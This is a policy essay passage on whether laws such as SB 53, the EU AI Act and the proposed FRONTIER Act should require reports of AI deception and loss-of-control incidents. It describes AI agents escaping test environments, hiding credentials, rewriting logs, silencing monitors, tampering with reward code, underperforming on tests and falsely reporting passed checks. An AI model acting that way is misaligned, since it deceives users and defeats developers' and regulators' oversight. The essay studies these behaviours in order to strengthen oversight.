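The AI Act's Article 5 comes closer to regulating what the system itself does. It bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if several conditions are met:

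- the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban has applied to models of all sizes since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

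An agent that deceived people in debt into paying money they did not owe, so that they could not pay their rent, might well fall under the ban. A false denial of a €20 refund probably would not, because the harm is too small. The coding agent is harder to classify. Its lie led the engineer to release a change that could harm patients, but one false line in a report is not clearly a "technique", and it is unclear whose purpose counts under the word "purposefully". The words "or effect" suggest that the company need not have wanted people to change their behaviour. However often a model lies, though, it does not break Article 5 unless someone makes a harmful decision as a result.

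### Do small lies lead to large ones?

All these laws address the effects of a lie or the conduct of the company behind it. The argument for including ordinary dishonesty in catastrophic-risk law is instead that small lies can warn of dangerous ones. If the same training makes a model lie about a refund and falsify a security log, the lie about the refund can expose the problem early, while the harm is small.

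Some experiments support this. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn rewards dishonestly, first through flattery and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task on which they had not trained it. In well under 1 per cent of trials, the model edited the program that calculated its reward, and occasionally it also tried to conceal the change. When the researchers trained it to stop flattering people, the tampering became less common but did not disappear.

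A second experiment found a stronger effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to put security flaws in code without telling the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely vanished when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The flawed code was the same in both cases, so the difference seems to have come from the model betraying its user.

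Other evidence points the other way. KnownLieBench reports that training a few smaller models on conversations chosen because they favoured the company did not make them lie measurably more often. Training on conversations selected for successful deception made the models' lies in ordinary conversations more effective, but the models still did not lie more often under a business incentive. Different models also lied in different areas, which fits badly with the idea that each has a single level of honesty. The training experiments used light training on few models, so they may have missed effects that would appear in a full-scale training run.

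xAI's results show how difficult it is to interpret a falling rate. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, dishonesty on MASK fell, and so did the rate at which the model acted against xAI's interests in staged tests, from 12 to 4 per cent. That is what a shared cause would predict. But xAI suggested that the better honesty score might come from a greater readiness to follow instructions. The company blamed the same change for a new weakness, as the model went along with harmful instructions from whoever configured it in 32 per cent of tests, up from 16 per cent. Higher scores for honesty therefore do not have to mean that a model is safer overall.

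The experiments justify paying attention to everyday dishonesty, especially when a developer finds that training has rewarded it. A habit of claiming that failed checks passed also matters directly if the developer plans to use the same model to check its own systems. But the evidence does not support predicting catastrophic behaviour from how often a model lies to customers. The large effects appeared after researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and nobody has shown that a model's score on a benchmark such as MASK predicts whether it will deceive its developer in real work.

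### Could the law simply require models to be honest?

A law could prohibit companies from offering models that state what they do not believe. It would cover the coding agent and the sales agent even if no one had suffered a loss. But someone would have to determine what a model believes. MASK asks the model several neutral questions and has to record "no belief" when the answers conflict. A court would have the same difficulty establishing what a model believed during a single conversation that nobody could repeat under identical conditions.

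Much legitimate writing also contains statements the model does not believe. People ask models for novels, practice debates, advertising copy and the opposing side's best argument. xAI changed its scoring because MASK counted some role-play as lying. A regulator would have to distinguish such writing from lying across millions of conversations, and a cautious company might respond by making its models refuse these requests.

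*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, proposed that models should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a competent system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard does not depend on what the model believes, so it is easier to judge from outside, and it resembles the standard of care in the Air Canada case. But it treats errors and lies alike, so it would improve accuracy without necessarily helping regulators identify deception. Someone would also have to decide which statements were false, which is simple for a refund policy but dangerous in a political dispute.

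In the United States, a general standard would face constitutional objections too. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements do not lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. Governments can still punish fraud and misleading commercial claims. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as anyone's protected speech, but a rule about what sales agents tell customers would be much easier to defend against these objections than a rule about everything a chatbot writes.

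These objections are strong against a law that makes every lie by a model an offence, but much weaker against asking developers to measure how often their models lie in defined situations. Developers can do this without anyone having to judge a particular conversation or restrict what users may ask for. The difficulty is choosing a test that companies cannot pass by changing the scoring.

### What developers gain from honesty training

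The state frontier laws give developers little reason to train models to be honest with users. A developer that reduced its coding agent's false reports from 40 in 1,000 to none would have the same legal duties as before. Adding a limit on lying to its framework would increase its legal exposure, as any specific promise there does.

The European rules give providers more of an incentive to reduce a model's tendency to deceive, because doing so makes it easier to justify the remaining risk to the AI Office. But providers choose many of the tests, and can get the same benefit by choosing ones in which their models rarely lie.

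Consumer law puts the most direct pressure on the businesses that deploy models. An airline that has to honour its chatbot's false promises has a reason to buy a more accurate model. Its incentive is weaker when a lie saves it money, such as by wrongly denying a refund, because most customers will not sue over a small sum and many will never find out. This pressure reaches developers mainly through their customers' choices, so published comparisons of models matter. If a comparison shows that one model lied in half of its test conversations and another in none, a business that chooses the first cannot easily claim that it had no way of knowing.

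For now, developers probably have stronger commercial reasons than legal ones to stop their models from lying to users. An engineer who has to repeat every check that a coding agent claims to have run saves little time by using it. Training can help. KnownLieBench found that training models on their more honest conversations significantly reduced how often they lied under a business incentive, and xAI reports that it penalises deceptive behaviour during training. But rewarding a model for appearing honest to a judge may also teach it to tell lies that the judge does not catch. A low rate of lying is not enough to rule this out, because KnownLieBench also found that models trained on successful deception lied about as often as before but more convincingly.

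## Should more deceptive behaviour have to be reported?

California officials, members of Congress and two AI companies have proposed changes to what frontier developers must report. Most would add incidents in which a model escapes control, and they barely change the deception clause. None was law at the start of December 2026.

### The proposals in California

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" includes conduct that hasn't harmed anyone. But the conduct must threaten an outsider, so the definition leaves out an agent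 that hides an administrator's credential on its developer's own cluster and rewrites the log. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, so legislators would still have to decide which findings a company must report to the state.

Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in controlling AI systems, argued that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that young companies often could not afford such costs. That objection is fairly weak here, because a company that can pay to train a model using more than 10^26 operations can probably also pay to monitor it.

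On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. One task was to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the summer's hackings, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That phrase does not mention deception. SB 53 already covers loss of control, but only where it causes death or injury, so the important change would be to drop that condition.

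The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The list of main proposals in the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes one to "expand safety incident reporting" but does not specify which new events would count. Under the proposals, companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). For an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 24 hours, according to the newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

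The existing 24-hour rule covers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even to one person. If legislators replaced those words with "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, the rule would start to cover an imminent billion-dollar cyberattack but would no longer cover a danger to one person. They could instead add "catastrophic risk" to the existing words, so that the rule covers both.

A shorter deadline would not by itself lead to more reports of deception. If an engineer found a falsified log on 4 March, a 48-hour deadline would require the company to report it by 6 March instead of 19 March. But the company could still argue that the 48 hours had not started, because it had not yet decided whether the log demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A 48-hour deadline suits a trigger that engineers can check quickly, such as whether a model got past a control.

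The report would also let the state order an emergency shutdown, and that power depends on early notice. According to Al Bayan's account of the report, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. If officials learned of a hidden credential only after a model had used it to copy itself to such a server, they might be unable to shut the copy down.

Another recommendation is to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This could matter for deception because outside firms run some of the tests in which models misbehave. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that, until harm has occurred, the act leaves it to employees to report specific risks from released models. This slightly overstates the gap, since the deception clause can apply before any harm, but it is accurate for a model that escapes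 openly.

The Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53 starts from a different problem, an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence first. In their summary, they call for sufficient information about serious incidents but do not propose a new reporting trigger. If the purpose is to collect evidence, though, a reporting clause that produced no publicly known report of deception in a year like 2026 is not working very well.

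California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, and *Newsom*, by the campaign group AI Special Session, urges him to call a special session before then. Jefferson Public Radio reported that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

### What Congress might do to the state clauses

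The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It has the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, except that unauthorised access to a model's weights and "loss of control of such model" would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. Its deception clause is the same in substance as California's, including the evaluation exclusion and the condition about catastrophic risk.

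*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the deadline as 72 hours and treats the loss-of-control item as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack regardless of what the agents did to their logs.

A company could dispute this reading, because the bill does not define loss of control. OpenAI could argue that it lost track of its agents but never lost control of them, because it was able to stop them as soon as it noticed them. Anthropic would have a stronger argument about its own three cases, because an outside firm had left the internet connection open. The Canary Institute wants the sponsors to add a definition that settles the point. Without one, the bill might not cover the incidents that made it urgent.

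| Proposal | New trigger | Deception without harm? | Deception during tests? | Deception of someone other than the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information | Only as part of such conduct | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Newsom's order | "A range of loss-of-control incidents" | Probably, if control is lost | Probably, since the summer's hackings happened in tests | Only if control is lost |
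| State report | Wider incident reporting, to be defined in legislation | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, or access to weights, without any harm; deception clause unchanged | Yes, if control is lost or the deception clause applies | Yes, if control is lost; otherwise only if the test was not designed to elicit it | Only if control is lost or the model gains access to weights |

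None of these would make the hospital's coding agent reportable for lying to an engineer about a safety check.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state law on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois acts among those affected. The federal clause would therefore replace all three state deception clauses. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports, but the state agencies that now collect them would lose their own reporting systems.

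The bill's wording would lose very little coverage of deception and would better cover models that escape without hiding it. The larger drawback is that California could not later adopt the wider reporting and 48-hour deadline that its own report recommends. The bill's list of framework contents also omits SB 53's duty to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. Companies would still have to address evasion of control as a form of catastrophic risk, and federal regulations could restore the more specific duty.

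The sponsors want one national standard. Representative Scott Peters contrasted the bill's uniform rules with a patchwork of fifty state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Concern about a patchwork is reasonable in general but weak here, because the three states already use the same deception clause. California also has a gentler way to avoid duplicate reports. Its emergency office may designate federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then follow those instead, according to the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal database.

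Critics also doubt that the federal system could replace the state laws it would pre-empt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the pre-emption and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. The Canary Institute points out that the official in charge would have no appropriated budget and no power to demand documents. It also warns that the bill does not tie pre-emption to the federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the state laws could stay blocked with nothing in their place.

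LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which leaked in October. According to the newsletter thezvi, it resembles the FRONTIER Act but has stronger pre-emption of state law, stronger transparency duties and weaker enforcement. One critic quoted in the newsletter concluded that the draft would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, said the draft was weaker than existing state laws on points including reporting deadlines, internal use and the types of risk covered. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who worked on SB 53, objected that the draft would also stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model.

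Bores also cited Anthropic's policy framework from June, in which the company said Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the framework's measures. By that standard, a draft weaker than the framework should not pre-empt state law.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though he preferred the FRONTIER Act. He suggested that someone could take safety seriously and still want to limit federal emergency powers, in case a president used them against a company he disliked. This is a serious argument for limiting shutdown orders, but a much weaker one for blocking state incident reports, which give nobody the power to stop a model. Anthropic's public response to the California report was warmer. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation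 and promised to keep working with the state's leaders.

### The case for hearing about near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm, which it describes as consistent with safety research in other fields. The hidden credential on the research cluster is a good example of a near miss. It shows how the agent got its access and why the monitor failed, so the company can fix both problems before they cause harm.

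Near misses are also more common than disasters with more than 50 casualties, which might give a regulator only one or two cases to learn from in a decade. With reports of near misses, the regulator could notice, for example, that agents at three companies had all learned to silence the same kind of alert.

Timing strengthens this argument. The Canary Institute observes in its commentary that today's misbehaving models are fairly easy to catch, and that training against detected misbehaviour tends to favour misbehaviour that is harder to notice. If that is right, evidence is fairly easy to collect now and may become harder to collect. This worry is more than theoretical, because OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra's reasoning has declined.

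When disclosure is voluntary, companies choose what to reveal, and they are most likely to withhold the least flattering cases. Opponents of wider reporting rules argue that voluntary disclosure already works. OpenAI did tell the public about its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic then searched its own logs. But Hugging Face had gone public first, and OpenAI had not disclosed most of the escapes it later acknowledged.

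Still, not every false statement is a near miss. There is little evidence so far that small lies predict catastrophic ones, so the near-miss argument is a much stronger case for reporting failures of control than for reporting dishonesty in general.

Commercial aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, people who report a near miss voluntarily and promptly almost always avoid discipline for it. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can demand evidence. The two systems complement each other because people will report things confidentially that they would hide from an investigator.

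This experience does not fully apply to SB 53, which fines large companies that fail to report but offers no protection to those that do. OpenAI gave state investigators its count of more than 80 escapes, and the figure then became part of the public case against the company. Another developer might conclude that counting escapes is unwise. Legislators could respond by barring the state from seeking penalties over an incident that a company reported on time, while leaving victims free to sue. The protection should end if the company repeats the same unsafe test. Otherwise, a company could keep avoiding penalties by reporting the problem without fixing it.

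Aviation also has thousands of crews whose reports can stay anonymous in a crowd, unlike those of a handful of frontier developers.

The American government created a similar investigating body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board produced a detailed account of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, but it could not compel evidence and no statute established it. The government dissolved it in January 2025, partway through another investigation. If California wants to learn from AI incidents over many years, it will probably have to write the investigators' powers into law.

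### The case against a wider duty

**Definition.** Lawyers and engineers can disagree for a long time about whether a model deceived anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites as a precedent the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident. The institute argues that such definitions determine whether a law is enforceable.

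This is a good reason to avoid a duty to report "all deceptive behaviour", but it does little to justify keeping the present clause, which already depends on deception and adds a condition about catastrophic risk that is even harder to apply. It is usually easier to tell whether an agent reached a server it was not supposed to reach than whether it meant to mislead somebody.

**Trivial reports.** Whether the state would receive too many reports depends on what developers must report. If a developer's agents completed a million tasks a day and made a deceptive statement in one task out of 10,000, a duty to report each statement would produce 100 reports a day from that company alone. A small state office could not read them usefully. OpenAI's 80 escapes, by contrast, would come to about three reports a fortnight even if they had all happened in one year. The state could reduce the load further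 by accepting one report for repeated incidents with the same cause.

The most serious objection to reporting what happens in tests is that it could discourage companies from running them. The Canary Institute raises a subtler risk. If every escape from a test environment requires a federal report, developers will want to train their models to stop escaping. That training could teach models not to try, or it could accidentally teach them to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall equally in both cases, so officials could not tell from the reports which had happened.

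The objection is weaker for incidents that reach outsiders, because those can become known without the developer's help. A duty to monitor like the one OpenAI proposed would limit the temptation to avoid looking for deception, but it would be hard to enforce without someone checking the monitors.

**Leaks.** A useful report may describe how a model defeated a security system, which a rival or a hacker could exploit if the report leaked. California's law keeps the reports out of public records and bars the state from including anything in its annual summary that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Someone could still steal the reports from the state or from another agency that received them. More reports would increase that risk, but the initial notice can be short, and the company can keep the logs for officials to inspect. California would need to give its emergency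 office explicit power to inspect them.

### Three ways to widen the rule

Legislators could require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not it uses deception. They could keep the deception requirement but remove the exclusion for behaviour during evaluations. Or they could replace reports of individual incidents with regular statistics on how often a developer's models deceive people.

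| Event | Present clause | Any circumvention of controls | Deception, including in evaluations | Periodic statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent openly switches off its monitor | No | Yes | No | Only if the count includes open circumvention |
| An agent rewrites a log to hide a credential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counted, perhaps months later |
| An agent rewrites a log to hide a ten-minute overrun | Probably not | Yes, if it got past the monitor | Probably not | Counted |
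| A model evades monitoring in a test built to see whether it can | No | Yes, unless the law exempts requested behaviour | Only if catastrophic risk materially increases | Counted |
| A model underperforms in a government test, and the developer knows the truth | No | Probably not | No | Only if the count includes outside tests |
| A coding agent lies to a hospital's engineer | No | No | No | Only if the count includes customers' use |

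Removing the evaluation exclusion looks like the weakest choice. It would have made little difference to the incidents of 2026, and in most of those it was doubtful that the model deceived its developer at all. It would mainly add reports of staged results. A researcher who tells a model to evade a monitor and watches it succeed has learned something important about the monitor, but a 48-hour report to an emergency office is a poor way to share that finding.

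The law would achieve more with a narrower edit that excludes only the behaviour a test's instructions asked for. If a researcher asks a model to escape an isolated system and it also attacks another company unasked, only the escape would be exempt. This would settle the dispute over whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" everything that agents did in it.

Requiring developers to report any circumvention of controls would have the largest effect, because it would cover models that break out without lying to anyone. California's vetoed 2024 bill and New York's original act came close to this, but both required reports only when the incident increased the risk of critical harm. "Controls" can mean anything from a sealed network to a rule against editing certain files, so an agent's edit to one wrong file would count as circumvention. The law could limit the duty to controls that keep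 a model off outside networks, restrict its access to weights and credentials, or allow people to monitor it and shut it down. It would still need an exception for minor events such as the ten-minute overrun, which could be counted in the statistics instead.

This design might miss a model that deliberately fails a test of its hacking ability. Such a model has not broken out of anything, but its developer may release it with too few safeguards. It would therefore be better to add circumvention to the list and keep the deception clause, as the FRONTIER Act does with loss of control. The reports should also record whether the model concealed what it did, because an escape that a falsified log hid for three weeks calls for a different response from one that staff noticed within a minute.

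Officials also learn nothing now about incidents that a company examined and decided not to report. Statistics would fill this gap. Each quarter, companies could report the number of alerts, the number that staff confirmed as deception, and the number that staff judged too minor to report. California could add these figures to the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers already send. It would have to set common definitions, because companies now choose their own.

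Reporting only the number of deceptive incidents would be misleading. Suppose one company runs 2,000 tests and finds deception in 40, while another runs 50 and finds none. Even if both models deceive 2 per cent of the time, the second company has about a 36 per cent chance of finding no deception. Companies would therefore need to report the number and type of tests as well as the results, along with the share of real use they monitor.

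Statistics also arrive too late for an emergency. If an agent hides a credential in January and the state receives the figures in April, the state has lost three months in which it could have asked the company to shut the agent down. Statistics work best for test results and minor cases, alongside prompt individual reports when a model defeats an important control in real use or unexpectedly does so in a test.
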